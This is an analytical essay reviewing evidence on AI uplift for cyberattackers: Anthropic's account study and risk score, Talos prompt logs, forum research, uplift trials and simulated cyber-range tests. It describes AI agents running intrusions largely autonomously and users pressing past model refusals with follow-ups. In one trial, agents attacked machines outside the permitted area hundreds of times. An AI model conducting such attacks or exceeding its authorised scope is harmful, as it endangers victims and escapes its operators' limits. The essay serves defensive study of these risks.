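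The study found the collection of data from a "local system" in 56 per cent of accounts, which seems to contradict this pattern because it sounds like work on a victim's computer. Yet exfiltration, the step in which the data leaves the network, made up less than 3 per cent of all observations. This is probably because a password-stealing program collects data from whatever computer it runs on, so its author counts as a data collector even if nobody ever used the program.

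Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are much less likely to use models for decisions inside a network than for preparation. That is true of the accounts as a whole, but many of their holders may never have entered a network. If only 100 of the 832 did, the 54 who used Claude for lateral movement would be more than half of them. The study doesn't report how many got that far, so we can't tell how likely intruders are to use AI once they are inside.

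### A risk score that adds its parts

The study gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts. The first, worth up to 35 points, is the threat from the user, based on how clear the intent is, how skilled the user seems, any links to known attackers, and efforts to avoid detection. The second, also worth up to 35, is how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for tools that can act on their own, such as Claude Code. Guru and colleagues call this part "vulnerability", though it doesn't refer to software flaws. The last 30 points are for actual or potential impact.

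Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such parts, but this score adds them. Suppose a man with a grudge against the furniture wholesaler has Claude write a working ransomware program and says openly what it is for, but there is no sign that he has used it. If he gets 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact, his total is 60. Multiplying the parts, each as a fraction of its maximum, would instead give 30/35 × 30/35 × 0, which is zero.

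A woman who gets half the points in every part has a total of 50 and a product of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 out of 100. The man with the ransomware ranks first by total but last by product, tied with people who have done nothing.

Multiplication works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any one ingredient fails. But Anthropic wanted to know which users deserve attention. Multiplication would give zero for a finished ransomware program that nobody has run, and it would be foolish to ignore the program until somebody does. Guru and colleagues give a second example, a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while playing with a coding agent. Multiplication would again give zero because the beginner means no harm, but Anthropic would still want to know about the exploit.

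Addition seems the right choice for this purpose, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will work. Ransomware with no victims and a clumsy operation that hurt several could both score 60. A rise in the average score therefore does not necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded.

### Skill, breadth and the perfect score

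Investigators have traditionally judged attackers by their technical skill and by how many techniques they use. In this study, neither correlated strongly with the risk score. Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the score, so that it would not be correlated with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Differences in skill therefore account for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

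The data support the claim that unskilled users often make requests as worrying as those of skilled users. Guru and colleagues go further and infer that skill only weakly predicts how much uplift a model gives, but the data can't support that because nobody knows what any of these users would have achieved without Claude.

Even the narrower claim depends on the skill grades, which Claude assigned from the users' prompts and tool use. An expert who types short orders may be graded as a beginner, and a beginner whose agent picks advanced tools may be graded as an expert. Random mistakes of this kind make a correlation look weaker than it is. The selection of accounts may do the same if investigators write up a case in detail only when the user is very skilled or very destructive, because people who are neither then drop out of the sample.

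The espionage group GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. This is good evidence that counting techniques can't identify the most dangerous users. Guru and colleagues say GTG-1002 stood out because of its orchestration. They may be right, but none of the score's three parts, as they describe them, awards points for orchestration as such. A state-sponsored group with obvious intent, an agentic tool and confirmed victims would have scored close to 100 anyway.

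Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample. The scoring method may explain some of that gap, since Guru and colleagues write that it gives activities such as lateral movement the highest risk weight.

### From 33 to 56 per cent

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second six months. Anthropic says this is consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

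Better detection could produce the same numbers. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches a fifth of each group, so it bans 200 low-risk attackers and 100 riskier ones, and the riskier group makes up 33 per cent of the bans. In the second half, it still catches a fifth of the low-risk attackers but catches half of the riskier ones. It bans 200 and 250, so the riskier share rises to 56 per cent even though the attackers have not changed.

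For better detection alone to explain the change in this example, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier user would have had to grow two and a half times relative to its chance of catching the others. That is a large increase for six months, so better detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Guru and colleagues say only that it may have contributed. They publish no detection rates, and even Anthropic could only estimate them.

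What the users did changed much less than their scores. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a network) rose by 8.9 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and tool development by 12 per cent. Guru and colleagues call this shift "subtle". Anthropic describes it more strongly in its own summary, writing that attackers are increasingly applying AI deeper in the attack. Lateral movement can't explain much of the jump in scores either. If the two halves were about equal in size, the jump of 23 percentage points corresponds to more than 90 accounts, but only 54 used Claude for lateral movement in the whole year.

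Scores could also rise faster than behaviour changes for at least two other reasons. The threshold for medium risk fell near the middle of the sample, with nearly half of all accounts above it, so a modest rise in everybody's score could move many accounts across. The score also rates what the model could contribute, and Claude improved during the year, so the same request from the same person might have scored higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would have come from the improved model rather than from a change in the person's behaviour.

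The other filters distort the sample in ways that are harder to estimate. People often choose Claude for programming, so a supplier known for voice cloning would presumably see fewer malware authors and more fraudsters. Long sessions with an agent leave more detail than a few questions to a chatbot, which may be one reason why 80 per cent of the users in the study had misused Claude Code. A request for ransomware is also easier to recognise than a request to list the computers on a network, which thousands of administrators make every day, so lateral movement would look rarer than it is. On the other hand, an agent that attacks a live network leaves plenty of evidence, so such a case is more likely to enter the study once somebody notices it.

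### Prompt logs from the attackers' own computers

A second kind of evidence comes from coding programs such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, which store logs of the user's requests on the computer where they run. Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, collected many of these logs from attackers and published an analysis in August 2026. It describes three main uses: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for vulnerabilities. Talos does not say how many logs or people it studied, so its cases can't confirm or correct Anthropic's percentages.

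Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. The least skilled attacker it describes understood little about programming and used a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. They seem to have controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model wrote a basic version but produced more and more objections as the purpose became clear, and the attacker could not repair or improve the program alone.

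The operator of a bulk-mail business was more capable. They knew a great deal about how mail providers treat senders but could not build software, so they left nearly all the development to an AI assistant. The assistant built a platform for tens of millions of addresses. But a digital signature that providers use to check a sender's identity failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail started to limit the messages. The operator also noticed several impossible statistics. In much of the recorded work, the assistant was repairing faults it had introduced. Talos still judges that AI greatly extended what this person could do, which seems fair, since the platform would not have existed without it.

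The top case is Hephaestus, an attack framework with more than a dozen specialised agents. It worked autonomously, from reconnaissance to establishing lasting access to victims' networks. Its operators compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Extensive use of AI did not guarantee a result. A Brazilian user's assistant issued more than 500 commands in total and tried about 1.9 million passwords on one website without a successful login. A Chinese speaker's assistant took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from live-camera services without an account, but it could not take control of a server with an exploit. A French speaker used AI to turn public research on a known vulnerability into a program for stealing credentials. The target list had 9,180 entries, and the files Talos recovered came from 54 of them.

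Talos's conclusion about skill can be reconciled with the weak correlation in Anthropic's study because they concern different outcomes. Anthropic's score rises when a user asks for something dangerous, and a beginner can ask for ransomware as easily as an expert can. Talos looked at how well the results worked, which depends heavily on the user's ability to notice mistakes, as it did for the FortiGate attacker. Talos's evidence is partly circular, though, since it judges users' skill partly by the quality of what they and the model built. The users' questions are a better guide, because someone who needs to ask how to run a script is not an experienced programmer, even if the script is sophisticated.

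Like the files from open servers, these logs come mostly from careless people, some of whom may not be criminals. Talos often could not tell whether a user testing a company's website had permission, and it thinks one of the most productive users was a legitimate researcher.

Another of its cases shows how easy it is to overstate AI's role in an attack. A Turkish-speaking operator had up to 582 machines mining cryptocurrency, reached through file-sharing programs with weak passwords or none. The operator used AI constantly to manage servers, but Talos found nothing in the conversations that directly connected AI with the mining tools. An investigator who had only the list of installed programs might have reported an AI-assisted attack.

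Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to partners of two ransomware gangs. According to the report, the servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and dozens of builds of the encryption program.

### A database of 289 published cases

The site *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tracks published attacks instead of accounts or logs. Its founder, Daniel Miessler, writes a newsletter on security and AI. He announced the site on 18 November in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), where he wrote that it had "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong".

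By 17 November the database contained 289 cases since January 2023 in which somebody had reported or credibly suspected AI use. It classes 197 as assistance to a human, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own. The last two groups together grew from none of the 27 cases from 2024 to 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

That trend matches Anthropic's, and a change in one company's detection can't explain it, because the cases come from many publishers. But the mix of crimes has also changed. All five entries for 2023 involve a faked voice or face, typically in a phone or video call, which leaves little for an AI agent to run. As intrusions replaced these frauds in the news, the share of autonomous attacks would have risen even if intruders had kept working in the same way.

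Publishers also have a reason to prefer writing about autonomous attacks. By the autumn of 2026, a criminal asking a chatbot to fix a script was no longer news, and few companies would have written a report about it. The site therefore probably includes a much smaller share of assistance cases, of which it lists 197, than of attacks run by AI, of which it lists 25. According to the site, it counts what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened".

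It grades 146 cases as confirmed. A case qualifies if the model's supplier, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and offers some evidence. A single company's account can be enough, and only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

Miessler also keeps an index of 154 free programs that connect models to attack tools. Fourteen have turned up in real attacks and seven in confirmed breaches. Most of the others may have no criminal users, or none that anyone has caught.

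### What criminals tell each other

People who read criminal forums have generally been less impressed by AI than the companies that investigate attacks. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* revisited several forums a year after the security company's first review in November 2023 and found many members still sceptical, though attitudes had shifted slightly. In April 2026, Schneier on Security's *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI* summarised a study of more than 160 forum conversations that found both growing curiosity and anxiety about whether AI works and what it would do to criminals' businesses. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports complaints about frequent errors and invented functions in AI-written code.

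The largest of these studies, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), is also among the most sceptical. The researchers searched a Cambridge University archive of criminal forums for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads from the three years after ChatGPT's release. They analysed about 3,200 in detail, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found that models mostly helped people who could already program, by replacing web searches and cheat sheets. Beginners got little from models and did better with ready-made scripts. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability.

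The researchers later extended the sample to 10 July 2026. From January onwards, many forum members had adopted Claude, but overwhelmingly for ordinary programming, and newcomers kept complaining that they could not produce anything useful. Those who used agents mainly had them do dull administrative work and manage fake accounts. The researchers conclude that, up to mid-2026, there was no empirical evidence that AI had seriously disrupted the "hacking" side of cybercrime.

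Their point about ready-made scripts suggests that toolmaking, the most common use of Claude, which Anthropic put at 69 per cent, may also be one of the uses that help attackers least, because criminals can already download or buy so many tools. Custom tools can have advantages, as the Monterrey attacker's did, but a user who spends a week getting Claude to write a mediocre password stealer may be no better off than one who bought a good one. The few who use Claude inside a network may gain more, because nobody sells a script tailored to a particular victim's systems.

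*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, found a similar concentration on preparation. It divides fraud into six stages, and the two in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money contain only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events. Because the study covers fraud rather than intrusion, its agreement with Anthropic's figures is suggestive at best. Both sources may also miss some AI use during the crime, if criminals talk more freely about their tools than about a crime in progress.

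Hughes and colleagues had a small open model sort the threads in their study. Roughly 80 per cent of those it selected were relevant, but it misclassified the kind of AI use a thread described almost every time. Anthropic's skill grades also came from a model, Claude, which is far stronger and may grade skill much better. Still, the correlation of 0.28 would be easier to trust if human experts checked a few dozen of the grades.

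The forum studies also have selection problems. Hughes and colleagues read open forums, which exclude invitation-only groups and state hackers, and they concede that people with a method that works may keep it to themselves. They argue that if AI had given criminals a real advantage, someone would have started selling guides and services based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. By 2026 criminals were selling a range of malware and tools advertised as "AI-enabled", according to Sophos' *AI in the underground*, though the company had not tested whether they did what the sellers claimed.

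A lack of discussion on a forum is also hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of AI-written articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, and they suggest that people stopped talking about the method because it had begun to work. The Dread study found that posts about AI drew no more response than other posts in the stage where AI came up most, and takes this as a sign that AI had become routine. If success can end discussion of a method, the lack of discussion about AI in intrusions is weaker evidence of failure than the sceptics suppose. Their argument is strongest for beginners, who come to open forums to ask for help and complain when something doesn't work. It is much weaker for groups like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who had their own tools and made their money from victims.

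## Trials that measure how much AI helps people attack

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps attackers is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit people, test their skill, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Everyone then attacks the same practice system with the same time limit. Random assignment spreads talent and experience roughly evenly between the two groups, so if the AI group does much better, AI is probably the reason. Ideally, researchers run separate trials for beginners and experts, because a model may help one and not the other.

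Uplift in such a trial can mean a difference or a ratio:

absolute uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

relative uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the success rate of novices from 2 to 10 per cent and that of experts from 60 to 80 per cent. Experts gain more in absolute terms (20 percentage points against 8), but novices gain more in relative terms, because they now succeed five times as often and experts only 1.33 times as often. Anyone who says that AI "helps novices most" should say whether they mean absolute or relative uplift. Relative uplift also has a ceiling, since experts who already succeed 60 per cent of the time can increase their success rate by a factor of at most 1.67. If nobody succeeds without AI, relative uplift is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

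It is difficult to compare people working with AI and people working without it reliably. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who have experience of uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. Participants told to work without AI can open a chatbot on a phone, whereas patients in a drug trial can't easily get a drug meant for the other group. Models can also change partway through a trial, so that early and late participants get different help. While preparing a cybersecurity study, one interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests.

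### Meta's trial of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Meta tested its model Llama 3 405B on 62 of its employees. Half were experts in attacking systems, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a second machine with a search engine and the model. The model was a chatbot without safeguards, and participants copied its suggestions across by hand. Each attack had four phases: finding the machine's services, spotting a weakness, getting in, and taking full control.

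The novices completed 32 phases in the first hour and 39 in the second. With 124 possible phases in each hour (31 people times four phases), their completion rate rose from 26 to 31 per cent, an absolute uplift of just under 6 percentage points and a relative uplift of 1.2. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model than without it. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

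Neither difference was statistically significant. For novices the p-value was 0.34, which means that if the model made no difference, about a third of such trials would still show a gap at least this large. For experts it was 0.75. Meta correctly reported that it had found no significant uplift, but this is easy to misread as a finding of no uplift. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have detected only large effects.

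The study also fell short of the ideal design because the hour with AI always came second. Meta randomised only the order of the two machines. Practice from the first hour would exaggerate the model's help, while any tiredness by the second hour would lead the study to understate it. Both machines were among the easiest on the training site that Meta used.

Most of the novices (22 of 31) felt they had learned faster with the model. But people's opinion of how much it had helped them reach their goals was almost unrelated to how much time they had saved (r = 0.04). This is a reason to be careful with forum posts where criminals praise or criticise AI, since they may be just as bad at judging its effect on their work.

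### RAND's trial for the British government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned a larger trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half with AI and half without. To study attackers below expert level, the researchers compared novices with "technical" users, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The AI group used chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

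The participants attempted three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical users 1.4 times faster. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion.

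An effect of 18 points can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a trial of this size. Suppose that 12 of 40 novices finish without AI and 19 of 40 finish with it (invented numbers again). The difference is 17.5 points, but the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 21 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 40 points. RAND's phrase "limited evidence" is therefore fair, and the trial gives little support to the claim that chatbots were useless to novices in 2025.

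Another problem is that the speed figures count only the people who finished. If AI helps some slow beginners finish who would otherwise have given up, their long times make the AI group look slower. The real gain in speed may then be larger than 2.2.

Hardly anyone completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. The chatbots could not get these people through in the time they had, but completion rates don't show how close people came to finishing. Results on the individual questions are more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, a gain that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. The motivation may matter less for criminals, since someone hoping for a ransom presumably needs less encouragement than a volunteer.

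Models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people get from commercial models with safeguards on. An attacker with an equally capable model that never refused would probably have gained more.

The results were out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than 20 dollars in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that needed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program hung.

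RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were beyond non-experts in 2025. That is a reasonable inference, but no novices took part in the second study, and we can learn little about defended targets from tests in which the model works alone. One model also benefited from progress another model had left on a target, so at least one result may look quicker and cheaper than it should. The comparison replaced old models with new ones and chatbots with an agent at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

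### Forty testers and an agent

The newest trial suggests that people still add a good deal to what an AI agent can do alone, at least when the model is a cheap one. If so, we can't judge how much the agent helps them from its own success rate alone. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid 40 people to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network and report its weaknesses. They matched the participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use Claude Code, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network.

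Security experts gave each confirmed finding 1 to 8 points for severity. The average total was 66 points with AI and 27 without. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 trials.

AI also helped people get further into the network. All 40 participants gained a foothold in the externally accessible part. Thirteen of the 20 with AI went on to find weaknesses in internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without. The absolute uplift was 50 percentage points and the relative uplift was 4.3. The relative figure is fragile because only three people without AI succeeded. If five had, it would have been 2.6.

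The researchers also let the same agent work alone. It found 22 weaknesses and scored 76 points, more than the average participant with AI, but it never reached an internal machine. It kept working on one web application that produced findings but no way in. One participant pulled the agent away from that same application when progress stalled, and got into the internal network through another. When the agent reported to a second participant that it had run out of options, the participant told it to explore more widely and also got in. A third accepted a similar report and stopped. Small decisions like these can determine how much an attacker gains. They need a person who can tell whether the agent has actually run out of options when it reports that it has, and the FortiGate attacker mostly could not.

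The highest score, 158, went to a participant without AI, while the highest with AI was 135. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the other group found, 11 of them serious. Of the 13 people who got into the network with AI, 12 used the same entry point. Two of the three who got in without AI went through a gateway that only one AI user tried, unsuccessfully. Attackers who share a model may tend to try the same entry points, which would help defenders, but one model and one network are too little evidence to tell.

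Fifteen of the 20 AI users also attacked machines outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 people without AI. The AI users made 505 such attempts and the others made 8. This is a serious fault for a professional tester, but a criminal has no permitted area, so an agent that attacks the wrong machines only wastes some of his time and perhaps sets off an alarm.

The AI users' reports were not much less reliable than the other group's. Yu and colleagues stress that reviewers rejected about a quarter of the AI users' claimed findings, but their figures imply that reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the other group's. The burden on reviewers therefore came mainly from the larger number of claims.

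The comparison with the control group may overstate how much AI helps. In a survey by the same researchers, 159 of 167 people with experience of penetration testing had used AI tools for it in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, most of the control group had just lost a tool they relied on and may have done worse than people who had never used one.

### Few trials and weaker substitutes

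AI companies have published very few trials of this kind. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven companies and credited only Anthropic with a trial, which concerned biological weapons. The list is incomplete, because it gave Meta no credit for the cybersecurity trial it had published a year earlier. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were not going to be published because of commercial or security concerns. System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, often leave out basic details. One interviewee complained that readers could not tell whether participants had been given a day or a week.

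Where there are no trials, people use weaker comparisons. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one person, the researcher herself, with the contestants in a hacking contest. She was a systems engineer who had never hacked anything, and she solved four of five challenges with an AI agent. The one she failed was also the hardest for the contestants, only a quarter of whom had solved it. This is good evidence that someone with no hacking experience can solve such challenges with an agent, but with only one person, we can't tell how much of the result came from the agent and how much from her engineering background.

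Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared contest teams that used AI with teams that did not. Teams with AI had a 3.89-fold advantage on challenges of medium difficulty, but only a 1.69-fold advantage among the top 5 per cent of teams. This resembles RAND's finding that weaker users gain more, but part of the pattern may arise because strong teams have less room to improve. If the figures are ratios of success rates, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, the top teams without AI solved at most 59 per cent of their challenges, and teams without AI solved at most 26 per cent of the medium ones. If teams chose whether to use AI, the keenest or best-equipped may have chosen it more often, which could inflate the measured advantage.

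### What each stage of an attack costs

Another method, which needs no trial, divides an attack into stages and estimates how much time and money each takes and how much AI could save. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this method. Ten of Google's specialists in attacking systems studied 13 famous attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. They estimated how many days each stage would take a colleague of average skill without AI, and how much the equipment would cost.

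A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total resources. Preparing the malware or exploit took 36 per cent on average, reconnaissance 19 per cent, and installing the malware only 3 per cent.

The shares matter because a saving in one stage affects only that part of the total. If a stage makes up a share *s* of the work and AI makes it *k* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

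In a hypothetical 40-hour operation, the attacker spends 16 hours writing tools. AI cuts those 16 hours to 2, making that step eight times faster. The other work still takes 24 hours, so the whole operation takes 26 hours and is only about 1.5 times faster. Even if writing the tools took no time, the operation would be only about 1.67 times faster. If the tools made with AI need 14 extra hours of repairs during the break-in, the operation takes 40 hours again. A claim such as "AI writes malware in a tenth of the time" is therefore weak evidence about the speed of the whole attack unless we know what else the attacker has to do.

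Google's percentages are expert opinion, and they depend heavily on the choice of cases. The SolarWinds espionage operation alone raised the average cost of the final stage, in which attackers carry out their aim, from 16,500 to 525,000 dollars. Famous attacks are also untypical. The FortiGate attacker got in by guessing passwords, without an exploit, so 36 per cent would be far too high a share for preparing one. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to measure the savings by testing models on each bottleneck, but their published tests of a Gemini model from early 2025 give success rates on practice challenges, which we can't convert into hours saved.

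### From cost to expected harm

The non-profit SaferAI has tried to estimate the damage itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

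The models calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the individual steps, because an attacker who fails at one necessary step fails altogether. Small improvements at several steps can therefore raise the overall chance sharply. Five steps with a 50 per cent chance each give about a 3 per cent chance of overall success. If AI raises every step to 70 per cent (an invented figure), the overall chance rises to about 17 per cent, more than five times as high.

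Murray and colleagues call the relative increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift", and the relative increase in the total number of attempts "volume uplift". A trial in which everybody attacks the same target can measure efficacy uplift quite well, but it can hardly measure volume uplift, which also depends on how many people decide to become attackers.

For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine human experts estimated each factor for AI systems of different ability, discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates. One expert's value for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently by mistake. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude to play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

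For the ransomware scenario, which has both human and Claude estimates, Claude's probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which result is closer to the truth, and agreement between experts would not settle it, since they might all be wrong in the same direction.

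The estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, given the AI of late 2025. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that it might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but Murray and colleagues think that part of the decrease came from how the experts expressed their uncertainty. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, which is awkward because the estimates use AI models' scores on two sets of hacking and software challenges, neither of which tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The structure of their work is more useful, because people who disagree about the danger have to say which factor they disagree about.

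### Ten attempts or five hundred

The same structure explains how an attacker can gain a great deal from AI without getting any better at attacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criminal attacks 10 companies a year with a 2 per cent chance of success at each, so he can expect 0.2 successes a year. If AI lets him attack 500 companies at the same success rate, he can expect 10. Efficacy uplift is 1, meaning no improvement, while volume uplift is 50. A trial that measured his success rate on one network like the furniture wholesaler's would show no benefit from AI.

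The success rate would probably fall if he attacked more companies and gave each less attention. But it would have to drop to 0.04 per cent, a fiftieth of the original rate, to bring him back to 0.2 successes a year. He would also have to attack different targets, unlike Claude's password guesses, which were all at the Monterrey water utility.

If an attacker spends 40 hours on each of 10 attempts a year, he works 400 hours. To make 500 attempts in the same time, he could spend only 48 minutes on each. Writing tools faster would not save enough time, since cutting each attempt to 26 hours would allow only 15 a year. He would have to hand nearly every step to software, including reading results and choosing what to try next. Agents therefore matter more for scale than chatbots do, even if both write equally good code. In the published examples, GTG-1002's operators needed well under 48 minutes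 for each run.

If the attacker can enter a target only with an exploit he doesn't have, even 500 attempts won't get him in unless one of his agents finds a new vulnerability along the way. This happened at the East Asian university.

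## Tests of AI agents on simulated networks

An attacker can hand nearly every step of an intrusion to software only if an AI agent can carry out the whole intrusion by itself. Early tests of AI models revealed little about this ability because they used single puzzles. In these "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to retrieve a piece of text, the flag, that testers have hidden in a deliberately flawed system.

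Models soon became good at such puzzles. No model could solve an expert-level one before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By then the institute, the British government body that had commissioned RAND's trial, was also testing models on cyber ranges. Ghanem (2025) had explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that puzzles were too simple and unrealistic to evaluate advanced models, and poorly represented the monitoring found in real networks.

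Small error rates also matter much more in a long attack than in a puzzle. With 32 steps and no retries, a model that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps finishes 19 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds at 99 per cent finishes 72 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry, which improves their chances, but they also have to remember what they found ten steps earlier and recognise where it is useful.

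### The Last Ones

The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. An agent starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore probably done less than half of the work.

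In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. The table shows how often models solved this range and two others, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, in the institute's tests.

| Model | Results published | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | none | – |
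| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | – | – | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to reliably show small differences between models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two successes for GPT-5.5 instead of three, which makes no practical difference. Even the rise from three to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck, since a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time if both were equally good. It matters more that a second company's model finished at all. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains are not limited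 to one family of models.

Results also depend heavily on the difficulty of the range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 per cent success rate on the ranges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) but never completed The Last Ones, so a claim that a model can "complete a cyber range" means little unless we know which range it was.

### Where the earlier models stopped

The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's failed attempts therefore got only a little further on average than Opus 4.6's, and much of the improvement came from the three attempts that got past the middle of the chain and finished.

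The Chinese model GLM-5.2 stalled earlier, after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The institute points out that the step counts aren't enough to determine why a model stalls. It may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. Better scaffolding might help an attacker's model sustain a long plan, but it probably can't supply a missing skill.

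Cooling Tower is a range focused on industrial systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure was not evidence that it would do badly with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the whole range.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it. In July the institute estimated that such models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, but it did not know whether they would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, then completed The Last Ones. Once a model is available for download, its maker can no longer monitor or ban its users, who can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

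### What more computing buys

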